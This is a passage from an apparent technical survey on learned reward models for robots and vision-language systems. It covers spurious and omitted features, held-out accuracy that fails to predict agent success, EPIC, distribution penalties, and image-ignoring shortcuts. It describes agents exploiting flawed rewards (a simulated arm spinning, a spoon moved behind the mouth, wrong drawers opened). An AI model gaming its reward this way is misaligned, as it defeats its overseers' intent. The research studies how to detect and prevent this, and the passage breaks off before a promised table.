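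Yet redundant inputs also helped. Supplying the computed positions and rotation matrices significantly improved the features and reduced the data needed to learn them, even though a network could in principle learn every feature from the 13 basic numbers. Positions make the laptop feature easier to learn, for example, because it is the horizontal distance between two points, cut off at 30 centimetres. With only joint angles, the network must first learn the arm's forward kinematics (the calculation that turns joint angles into positions), with its nested sines and cosines, from a handful of traces.

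Counting redundant inputs is a poor way to judge how much harm they do. The gripper's position can be computed from the joint angles in every state, but the elbow's position can substitute for the gripper's only along the recorded paths. Bobu and colleagues' final list also leaves out the joint angles, so the computed positions replaced them.

### Choosing inputs by a held-out test

A feature usually depends on either positions or orientation, so Bobu and colleagues devised a heuristic to choose between them:

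1. Divide the inputs into two groups, the 27 positions and the 9 orientation entries.
2. Train a separate network on each group for 10 passes through half of the traces.
3. Measure each network's loss on the other half.
4. Keep the group with the lower loss and train a new network on it with all the traces.

The heuristic chose the right group in about 85% of experiments. On average, it removed the damage to the two badly affected features, but the results varied more from run to run. When it chose the wrong group, the learned feature was worse than with all 36 inputs, because the network lacked the information it needed.

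The 85% is less impressive than it looks because five of the six features depend on positions, and only keeping the cup upright depends on orientation. If the average counts the six features equally, a rule that always picked positions would be right 83% of the time, but always wrong about the cup.

A more basic limit is that the held-out half comes from the same person recording the same kind of movement. If the gripper always tilts a certain way as it leaves the laptop, it does so in both halves, and orientation passes the test. The heuristic also can't separate the gripper's position from the elbow's, since both belong to the same group. Bobu and colleagues call for more reliable solutions and suggest that the robot could instead ask the person which group is relevant.

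### How much do extra inputs cost elsewhere?

Later work outside reward learning gives mixed results. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) tests how extra state variables affect behaviour cloning, in which a network copies a demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. With 100 demonstrations of a simulated task, the error in the final state rose from 0.5 with 8 state variables to 7.4 with 32, although all the added variables were irrelevant to the task. The experiment deliberately used too few demonstrations for behaviour cloning to solve the task with 16 variables, so these figures describe learning from scarce data, which is also the usual situation when people teach robots. The paper's own training penalty kept the error between 0.2 and 0.9.

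*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that extra variables had little effect on planning with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The planner's training target is a distance between states, and the paper compares distances over a short list of variables with distances over the simulator's full state, including velocities and redundant coordinates. Using the full state did not consistently worsen performance across four tasks. The results come from a single training run, and they may not apply to reward models. A distance target specifies how every variable counts, whereas a reward model has to infer this from human judgements and can come to rely on the wrong variable.

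In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) compare representations for rewards learned from video demonstrations. One method takes pixels, another takes the bounding boxes of detected objects, and their own takes a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the distances between them. Each method's reward is the negative of the distance to the goal in a learned space, so a successful attempt should collect a smaller total penalty than a failed one. On a task in which a robot puts shoes in a box, they divided the average total reward for successes by the average for failures. Because both totals are negative, a ratio below 1 means that successes score higher, and a lower ratio is better.

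| Inputs to the reward | Original colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.898 | 1.759 |
| Object boxes, including the robot | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Object boxes, without the robot | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| Object graph, including the robot | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Object graph, without the robot | 0.629 | 0.629 |

After Protopapa and colleagues changed the colours of the scene and the objects, the pixel-based reward penalised successful attempts 76% more than failed ones. The other rewards did not change, because colour is not among their inputs. For the same reason, they could not represent a person's preference for having the red shoes in the box and the blue ones left out.

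Removing the robot from the inputs improved the graph-based reward but made the box-based reward worse. The robot moves as the task progresses, but its motion is not itself progress. Its position relative to a shoe may still give a simpler model information it needs. The best choice of inputs therefore depends partly on the model.

The methods compared differ in more than their inputs. Policies trained on the pixel, box and graph rewards pulled an umbrella out of a stand in 1%, 4% and 93% of attempts, but the graph method also adds a learned bonus for reaching the goal. Without that bonus, the shoe-task policy for opening the box succeeded in 86% of attempts, and the one for placing the first shoe in only 2.5%. The object data also came from simulator annotations, so the object-based methods did not have to find the objects in an image.

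### Leaving out an input that matters

Shortening the list of inputs removes opportunities for spurious correlation, but it can also remove a causal feature. Suppose that the box-lifting arm's state lists each box's redness x_s but not its size x_c. The true reward is the size, with a weight of 1, and redness has a true weight of 0. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, size splits into a part that redness predicts and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with redness:

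$$R=1\cdot x_c+0\cdot x_s,\qquad x_c=0.8\,x_s+e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R=0.8\,x_s+e.$$

A linear regression that sees only redness gives it a weight of 0.8. In general, the learned weight on the visible feature is

$$\hat w_s=w_s+w_c\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_s,x_c)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_s)}.$$

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that it is the product of the hidden feature's weight and the coefficient for predicting the hidden feature from the visible one. The bias is zero if the hidden feature has no weight or if the two features are uncorrelated. The visible feature may also have a true weight of its own. If redness had a true weight of 1, the regression would give it 1.8.

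When the model's inputs included both features, unlimited data with labels based on size could bring the weight on redness down to zero. With size hidden, more data only makes the estimate of the 0.8 weight on redness more precise. That weight is the best one for predicting reward on the training distribution, where it leaves an average squared error of 0.36. If the correlation between size and redness changes to −0.8, the error rises to 2.92, almost three times the error from giving every box the same score.

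Preference pairs add a complication, because Bradley–Terry fitting is logistic regression. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on causal inference in epidemiology, discusses the odds ratio, the measure of association that logistic regression estimates. Even when a relevant variable is uncorrelated with the visible one, omitting it can pull the odds ratio towards no effect, though it can't reverse the association. If the differences between paired boxes follow the numbers above and are normally distributed, the weight on redness is about 0.75 instead of 0.8.

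*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds how much true reward a learner can lose when it can't see some features. With the true reward's weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the "teaching risk" ρ for such a learner is the square root of the sum of the hidden features' squared weights. If a visible feature has weight 0.8 and a hidden one 0.6, ρ is 0.6. A learner that exactly matches the demonstrator's totals for every visible feature may still fall short in true reward by up to ρ times the distance between the two behaviours' full feature totals. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce ρ, but adding the hidden feature to the learner's inputs does.

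Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell, where the reward is 0, so all the reward weight is on hidden features and ρ is at its maximum of 1. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, but this learner can't distinguish it from its mirror image, which goes left and alternates between the two worst. A demonstrator who worries about the worst case does better by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, because the mirror image of that behaviour is less bad.

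### A feeding robot that cannot see the food

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out an input, using a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward depends on the distance from spoon to mouth, the effort of the movement, the forces on the person, and what happens to the food. When the reward model received all of these, the resulting policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When it received no information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

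An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without observing the food, so the task can be done without that information even though the reward can't be learned that way. The true reward still depended on the food at every step, so the agent could find movements that don't spill through trial and error. The reward model had to predict which approach to the mouth people prefer, but its inputs left out the food information that distinguished one approach from another.

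Its weights shifted much as the formula for omitted-variable bias would suggest. Compared with the fully informed model, it gave more weight to one joint angle, two components of the action, and one component of the vector from spoon to mouth. The joint angle does not affect the true reward, so it could only be a stand-in. Because the distance from spoon to mouth does affect the true reward, the extra weight on that component resembles the 1.8 in the example above.

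Full information may not guarantee success as high as 97.3%, because another fully informed reward model in the same study led to only 60.3% success, probably with a smaller network. The drop to 4.0% is large compared with either figure. The problem was also detectable on the training distribution, where Tien and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. A missing causal feature can leave some preferences unexplained, but a spurious feature that matches the causal one in the training data produces no such warning sign.

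Bobu and colleagues' robot uses a similar signal to decide when to ask for a new feature. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person used much more force than that, they were probably trying to change something the robot has no input for. The test should be less reliable when a known feature changes along with the missing one, because the known feature appears to explain the push.

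Demonstrations can also fail to show whether a feature matters, even when the robot has that feature as an input. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a demonstrator who attends to some features more than others. In their model, the probability of a trajectory depends on each feature's weight only through the product of that weight and the attention the feature received. If someone concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances, the product for the laptop is near zero, and the demonstrations fit equally well whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. Merker and colleagues ask for new demonstrations that address the neglected feature, after a language model has narrowed the list to features likely to matter. Narrowing the list keeps the search manageable, because each extra feature doubles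 the number of combinations the robot has to consider.

### The right information in the wrong form

In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, the point of contact has moved far enough since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model received the tool's current and previous positions, its position relative to the itch, and the forces. These inputs were enough to work out whether a scratch had occurred.

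The model still failed to learn the task, even with 52,326 preference pairs and no labeling errors. The resulting policy succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97.0% for an agent trained on the true reward. Neither using a larger network nor removing the distractors solved the problem. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just completed a scratch.

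The indicator adds no information, because the other inputs already determine it, but it makes the rule easier for the network to find. Force is useful only in contact with the itch, and movement counts only while the tool is touching the skin, so no single input is good or bad in every situation. Yet in the model without the indicator, each input's effect on the score stayed nearly constant throughout a trajectory, as it would in a weighted sum. Tien and colleagues suspect that the model settled on simple correlations involving a few variables that held throughout a trajectory, and so missed the context-dependent rule. The computed positions in Bobu and colleagues' experiments probably helped for the same reason, since the network didn't have to learn to calculate them from a few examples.

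To write the "scratched" indicator, someone has to know what counts as a scratch and express it in code, which is most of what the reward model was supposed to learn from people. Feature traces don't require code, but they suit quantities that change gradually, such as distance. A scratch either happens or doesn't, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such discontinuous features cumbersome to teach with traces.

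## Why can a reward model pass its held-out test and still produce bad behaviour?

Engineers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training. These pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so high accuracy shows that the model ranks that kind of behaviour correctly. An agent then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the test. Tien and colleagues measured how badly agents can behave even when the reward model's test accuracy is high, using three simulated tasks: Reacher, feeding a person, and scratching an itch.

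### High accuracy, low success

Tien and colleagues used tasks with a known true reward. They trained an expert agent on that reward, then made it act at random on 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its steps, which gave 324 trajectories. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from all 52,326 possible pairs of these trajectories and was tested on 1,770 pairs from 60 others. In every pair, the true reward determined which trajectory was labelled better. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

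The dataset is less informative than its size suggests because its pairs only rank 324 trajectories, which takes at most about 2,240 bits. The test is also fairly easy because, if the six noise levels were equally common, 85% of its pairs would compare trajectories with different amounts of randomness.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first agent | Learned reward's score for the second agent |
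|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Two checks rule out poor training as the cause of the failures. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded, so the tasks were learnable. The failing agent also scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one, whereas an undertrained agent would have scored lower.

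In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body has to run, the agent's training was at fault. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly ranked the expert, at 816 points, above the new agent, at 191. Tien and colleagues note that the true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching.

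### How a small weight on speed makes an arm spin

In the Reacher training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds. The network therefore gave speed a small positive weight, although speed has no effect on the true reward. Within the range of speeds in the data, this weight hardly changed any ranking. But the agent could move the joints much faster. It folded the arm and spun it, and the speed term then added more to the learned reward than reaching the target would have.

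Two other faults in the model made this easier. It rewarded a larger gap between fingertip and target along one axis, and it rewarded torque at one joint, although the true reward penalises effort. Even so, it correctly gave a lower score to a folded arm that wasn't spinning than to an arm that reached the target.

A simple example shows how small the weight can be. Suppose the true reward is x_c and the learned score is x_c + 0.1x_s, with both features measured in standard deviations of the training data. If the differences between paired trajectories are normally distributed and the two features are uncorrelated, the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly is

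$$\frac{\arctan(0.1)}{\pi}\approx 3.2\%.$$

Its test accuracy is 96.8%, about the same as in Reacher. Suppose an agent can gain 3 units of x_c by doing the task or 50 units of x_s by spinning, but can't do both. The task is worth 3 points and spinning is worth 5, so the agent spins. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the 3.2% error rate more precisely. The harm caused by the weight on x_s depends on how far the agent can increase x_s, which depends on the robot's motors and joints.

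### A causal input with the wrong sign

In Feeding, the reward model learned the wrong relationship between the reward and an input that does affect the true reward. The true reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, whichever side the spoon is on. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon forwards always reduces the distance. The model learned to reward forward movement, as if the reward depended on the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of its absolute value.

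Let x be the spoon's position along the line of approach, with the mouth at zero and negative values in front of it. The true score is −|x| and the learned score is x, so the two are equal in front of the mouth. At x = 0.3, behind the mouth, the true score is −0.3 but the learned score is +0.3. The agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Deleting distractors can't correct this error, because the signed difference is not a distractor. In Feeding, deleting them brought no clear benefit. The data would have to include approaches from behind. Supplying the distance itself instead of its signed components should also help, since the model would no longer have to learn where the slope reverses. The itch-scratching model made the same mistake with the tool's position and also put too much weight on the movement of two joints. Its agent turned the end of the arm in circles near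 the itch.

### Distractors, label noise and network size

In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost linearly with the number of distractors they removed, and improved drastically when they removed them all. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the training data contained some evidence against the spurious features. The removed inputs include the joint speeds, without which the model can't reward spinning directly.

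They then simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator. One chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance dropped sharply. The Bradley–Terry annotator and the one that skipped pairs produced test accuracies at least as high as perfect labels did. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

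The result for the Bradley–Terry annotator is surprising, because with unlimited data an exact fit to such labels recovers the true weights. This annotator also mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. But the pairs covered only a few hundred trajectories, and increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 appeared to make the agents worse. The large-sample guarantee therefore gives little assurance at this scale. Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone.

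Larger networks did not reliably fix the problem. In Feeding, performance improved steadily with network size when the largest dataset was used. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 pairs, larger networks did worse.

### What the diagnostic measures showed

At each step of a trajectory, a saliency map shows how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. In Reacher, this slope was small for speed, so the map alone would not have looked alarming. But Tien and colleagues plotted it beside the range each input covered during the agent's behaviour, and the range for speed was very large. In Feeding, the slope for the signed difference stayed nearly constant when it should have reversed at the mouth.

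KL divergence measures how different two distributions are, as the average log-ratio of their probabilities. Tien and colleagues estimated it with a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those in the reward model's training data. Noisy labels raised the estimate in three of four comparisons, most clearly in Feeding, where it rose from 4.7 to 13.2. Removing distractors lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6 in itch scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. A high value suggests that the agent has moved outside the training data, but it can also occur because a competent agent behaves differently from a dataset made up largely of half-random behaviour.

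The third measure, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to ignore changes that never affect which policy is best. One such change is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Another is adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any bounded function of the state. EPIC cancels these additions by converting each reward R to a standard form,

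$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, 0.707 means none, and 1 means the rewards are opposites. The table gives the distances that Tien and colleagues found between learned and true rewards, with the implied correlations in brackets.

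| Reward model | On its training data | On the trained agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Perfect labels, Feeding | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Noisy labels, Feeding | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data, but its scores did not correlate with the true reward on the agent's behaviour. Noise also reversed the ranking of the two Feeding models, though all four correlations in that comparison are too high to explain much of the difference in behaviour.

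These reversals are consistent with the theory behind EPIC. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimising the wrong reward loses at most a constant times K·D of the true reward, where D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition. If such a policy reaches states that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply. They demonstrate this with a maze reward that has a false goal in a rarely visited spot. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random exploration and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the false goal. Agents trained on this reward did very badly.

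In the same maze, a reward learned from preferences led to near-expert behaviour, so learned rewards don't always fail. *STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC for not bounding the share of attainable reward an agent could lose. It also proves that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically.

### Keeping the agent near the data

Performance got worse when Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving the training data, which might have prevented failures that begin outside that data. They subtracted a multiple of the estimated KL divergence from the learned reward, trying multipliers from 0.01 to 10. The penalty came from a classifier that they trained beforehand and then froze. They suspect that the agent exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

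A penalty worked much better for Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, who kept retraining the classifier as the agent changed. They also measured departure from a base policy that already behaved acceptably, instead of from a mixture of good and bad trajectories. Their theoretical guarantee is

$$\Delta R\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

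Here ΔR is the agent's gain over the base policy in true reward and ΔR̃ is its gain in the imperfect reward, both in standard deviations. The correlation between the two rewards on the base policy's behaviour is r, and χ² measures how much the states and actions the agent visits differ from the base policy's. At r = 0.95, a gain of one standard deviation in the imperfect reward guarantees a gain in true reward only if χ² is below about 10.

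In a simulation of insulin dosing, the true return (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after unpenalised training. Training with a KL penalty on action probabilities, the kind commonly used for language models, gave −73.4, while training with the χ² penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6. Small changes in dosing added up to very different glucose levels, which a penalty on actions alone didn't prevent. Four of the five rewards in these experiments were written by hand, so the results show that a penalty can work, but not that it would have worked with the learned reward in Reacher.

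Another option is to collect new labels on the agent's own behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest agent. Test error remained low, but the agent still performed poorly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had better results with small language models. They retrained the reward model from its original starting point in each of four rounds, and the best variant used pooled data from all rounds. The gap between the learned score and the score of a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, shrank over the rounds but did not close.

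### Does the finding hold outside these simulations?

Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could show with certainty that the learned one was wrong. However, the harm they attribute to noise depends on how they simulated annotators' errors. Their distractor experiment also needs inputs that each have a separate meaning, unlike pixels and embeddings. The three main tasks have between 13 and 42 such inputs. Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether small differences are real.

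Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found similar failures in small grid worlds, again with simulated labels. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples while the agent moves. Trajectories that head straight for the goal end with still water, so in some runs, but not others, the reward model learned to reward still water. The agent could then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

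Watching an agent succeed is not a sufficient test either. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) took HalfCheetah rewards learned alongside an agent, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. When the original agent had trained for longer between batches of comparisons, it ran better but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had come to consist mostly of good running, so the reward model had little information about how to score an untrained agent.

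Some recent evidence favours held-out tests. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score simulated robot videos and found a correlation of 0.83 between the models' held-out accuracy and the success of agents trained with them. They compared an untrained model with checkpoints from different stages of training, so the accuracies probably differed by much more than 98.5% and 99.5% do. They also fine-tuned a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, which limits how far the agent strays.

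For language models, how well benchmark accuracy predicts results also depends on the kind of optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts results when a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For reinforcement learning, results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on that benchmark and improvement after reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that training applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses, which may differ from the benchmark's, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out.

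*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the study by Tien and colleagues, and it uses camera images and includes a physical robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues told a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers and fine-tuned its policy with rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose visual reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with the Robometer-trained policies, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on completion.

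Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time for wrong-drawer failures, barely better than guessing, but these made up only about a sixth of all failures. Most of the others showed little progress and were easy to score.

Unlike the spinning arm, this failure required no unfamiliar behaviour. The optimal-policy formula behind DPO explains why it became more common. When optimisation is light, meaning that β is large, an outcome c gains probability if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts:

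$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Successes scored highest, but both outcomes scored well above the overall average, so both became more common.

The formula needs only the initial policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. They label a few hundred attempts by outcome and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. In nine studies by Luo and colleagues, this check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and seven of the predictions were made before training. One prediction was for a task in which the arm had to stack a particular cube. The check predicted an increase in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from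 20% to 69%. The share fell to zero in the other two.

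## Which shortcuts do reward models take when they judge images and video?

Tien and colleagues could stop Reacher's reward model from rewarding joint speed directly by deleting the speeds from its input. Size, colour, background and viewpoint all affect the same pixels in a camera image, so engineers cannot delete one of them in the same way. They choose a camera, a resolution and a pretrained network, and those choices determine which features are available to the reward model.

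When a reward model scores an image wrongly, it may have made a perception error or relied on a spurious feature. A perception error is a failure to register something that matters, such as whether a drawer has opened. Two experiments can tell these faults apart. If only the drawer changes, from closed to open, and the score stays the same, the model has made a perception error. If changing only the background changes the score, the model relies on the background. Both faults can occur together, because a model that can't make out the outcome may fit its training labels by using features that tend to accompany it.

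### How a network scores a picture

The simplest design needs no preference data. CLIP is a pretrained pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which gives similar embeddings to a picture and a caption that match. As Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARVL*, engineers often reward a robot by the similarity between the embedding of the instruction, e_l, and that of the current camera image, e_o:

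$$r=\frac{\langle e_l,e_o\rangle}{\lVert e_l\rVert\,\lVert e_o\rVert}.$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The formula doesn't separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Moving the camera changes the image embedding e_o, which changes the score unless the angle stays the same.

In a second design, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and outputs a progress score.

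The third design is a preference model for generated images, which takes a prompt and a picture and returns one number. Engineers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula to people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. The same approach works for a chatbot's answers to questions about a picture. In that case the reward model receives the picture, the question and the answer, so it can predict the label from features of the text as well as the image.

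### Judging answers with the picture removed

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much such reward models use the image. Each example in their three datasets has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. In VLFeedback, the model GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the worse answers are good ones with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, the better answers are a model's answers after people corrected the mistakes.

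Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset, with and without the images. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset, again with and without the images.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
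| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Models that never received an image were at most 1.7 points less accurate than models that always did. That alone doesn't prove a fault, because some answers are worse whatever the picture contains, for example if they are incoherent or don't address the question. But much of what the models learned didn't carry over to other datasets. Their accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model scored 100% on its own test and 47.8% on RLHF-V, where guessing would give 50%.

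POVID shows how such a shortcut can arise. The details inserted into its worse answers often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can identify those answers without checking the image. Differences in length explain little of this, since text-only models stayed highly accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of better and worse answers. The amount of training data also made little difference, as models trained on 3,000 and 79,000 VLFeedback instructions scored 78.8% and 79.3% on the other datasets.

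The image was available in training, and the task requires it, but the model could predict the labels more easily from the text. Once the model ranks nearly every POVID pair correctly and with high confidence from the text alone, little gradient remains to increase its use of the image.

Part of the drop between datasets could be due to GPT-4V and the people who corrected answers applying different standards. To link the drop to reliance on text, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model ranked the pair correctly. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Those pairs may be harder for any model, so the gap probably overstates the reliance on text.

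Changing the training gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full one and multiplied the full model's loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{full}}},$$

where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the full model gives the correct ranking a probability of 70%. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the weight is 0.13, and if the text-only model gives it only 20%, the weight is 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text misleads. A pair that both models get equally wrong, perhaps because its label is mistaken, receives a weight of 0.5. After training, engineers discard the text-only model.

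This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain was smaller for models with two and four billion parameters, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. The data and images were the same as before, so the models could already have made better use of the images.

The shortcut also affected which answers the reward model selected. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4o grade it. When the reward model was trained the ordinary way, this selection gave worse results than no selection in three of nine combinations of training set and benchmark, in one case lowering the grade from 43.4 to 39.9. With the reweighted training, selection improved the results in all nine.

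### Changing only how the image is encoded

If reward models favour text because it is easier to use, making visual information more accessible should reduce their reliance on text. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail. Accuracy stayed the same on familiar data and rose somewhat on unfamiliar data, except for the VLFeedback model, which already generalised fairly well to unfamiliar data. Going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced the reliance on text. The visual encoder was frozen throughout, so its features could not adapt to the task.

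Zhou and colleagues compared CLIP with another encoder for a robot's reward. They mapped CLIP's embeddings of images from five simulated tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and found that the embeddings clustered by viewpoint instead of by task. In another test, the CLIP reward fluctuated as a robot successfully pressed a button, and sometimes fell as the robot neared the goal.

To separate the scene from the viewpoint, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images with two encoders, one for each. A decoder had to combine the scene code of one image with the view code of another to reconstruct the first scene from the second viewpoint. It can do this only if the scene code contains the positions of the robot and objects, and the view code contains the camera position. After training, they discarded the view encoder and computed the reward from the scene code.

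The policy in these experiments received the simulator's internal state, not images, so the choice of encoder could affect it only through the reward. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned encoder with the original CLIP encoder and kept the rest of their method, the robots performed consistently worse. They did much worse in a second simulator with another robot and a different visual style, where the fine-tuned encoder still led to high success without further training. Fine-tuning therefore probably did more than familiarise the encoder with the first simulator's graphics. However, the fine-tuning objective also included a CLIP-based term, so better matching of images to text may account for part of the gain.

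This is evidence that the reward relies on viewpoint, an irrelevant feature, although no preference data taught CLIP to favour one viewpoint over another. The feature was already prominent in the representation, and the similarity formula passed it on to the reward. In a comparable case, Protopapa and colleagues' pixel-based reward, which was learned from videos, favoured failed attempts after the colours changed.

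Zhou and colleagues also reduced irrelevant variation without naming it. They took the difference d between the embeddings of a starting image and a goal image, and applied

$$P_d(x)=\left(\alpha\,\frac{dd^{\top}}{\lVert d\rVert^2}+(1-\alpha)I\right)x$$

to the change x since the start. The component along d stays the same, while everything at right angles to it shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. Leaving this step out slowed learning but didn't lower the final success rate. A limitation is that d contains every difference between the two pictures, including accidental ones. That may be why goal images from an image generator led to faster learning than frames from the simulator, though with more variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generated images matched the written goals more closely and avoided incidental details.

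### Scoring a robot's progress from video

In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues tested how well 22 vision-language models score videos of real robots from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task completed). A model's error is its average distance from the correct scores, which people had checked for all 2,831 examples. GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model in this comparison of systems from 2025 and earlier, had an error of 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data, had an error of 0.906. The eight-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained to score such videos had the lowest error, 0.665, but its error ranged from 0.100 to 1.394 across the datasets in the benchmark.

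They then used two of these models, and a person, to reward a real arm. The table gives success in 20 trials per task.

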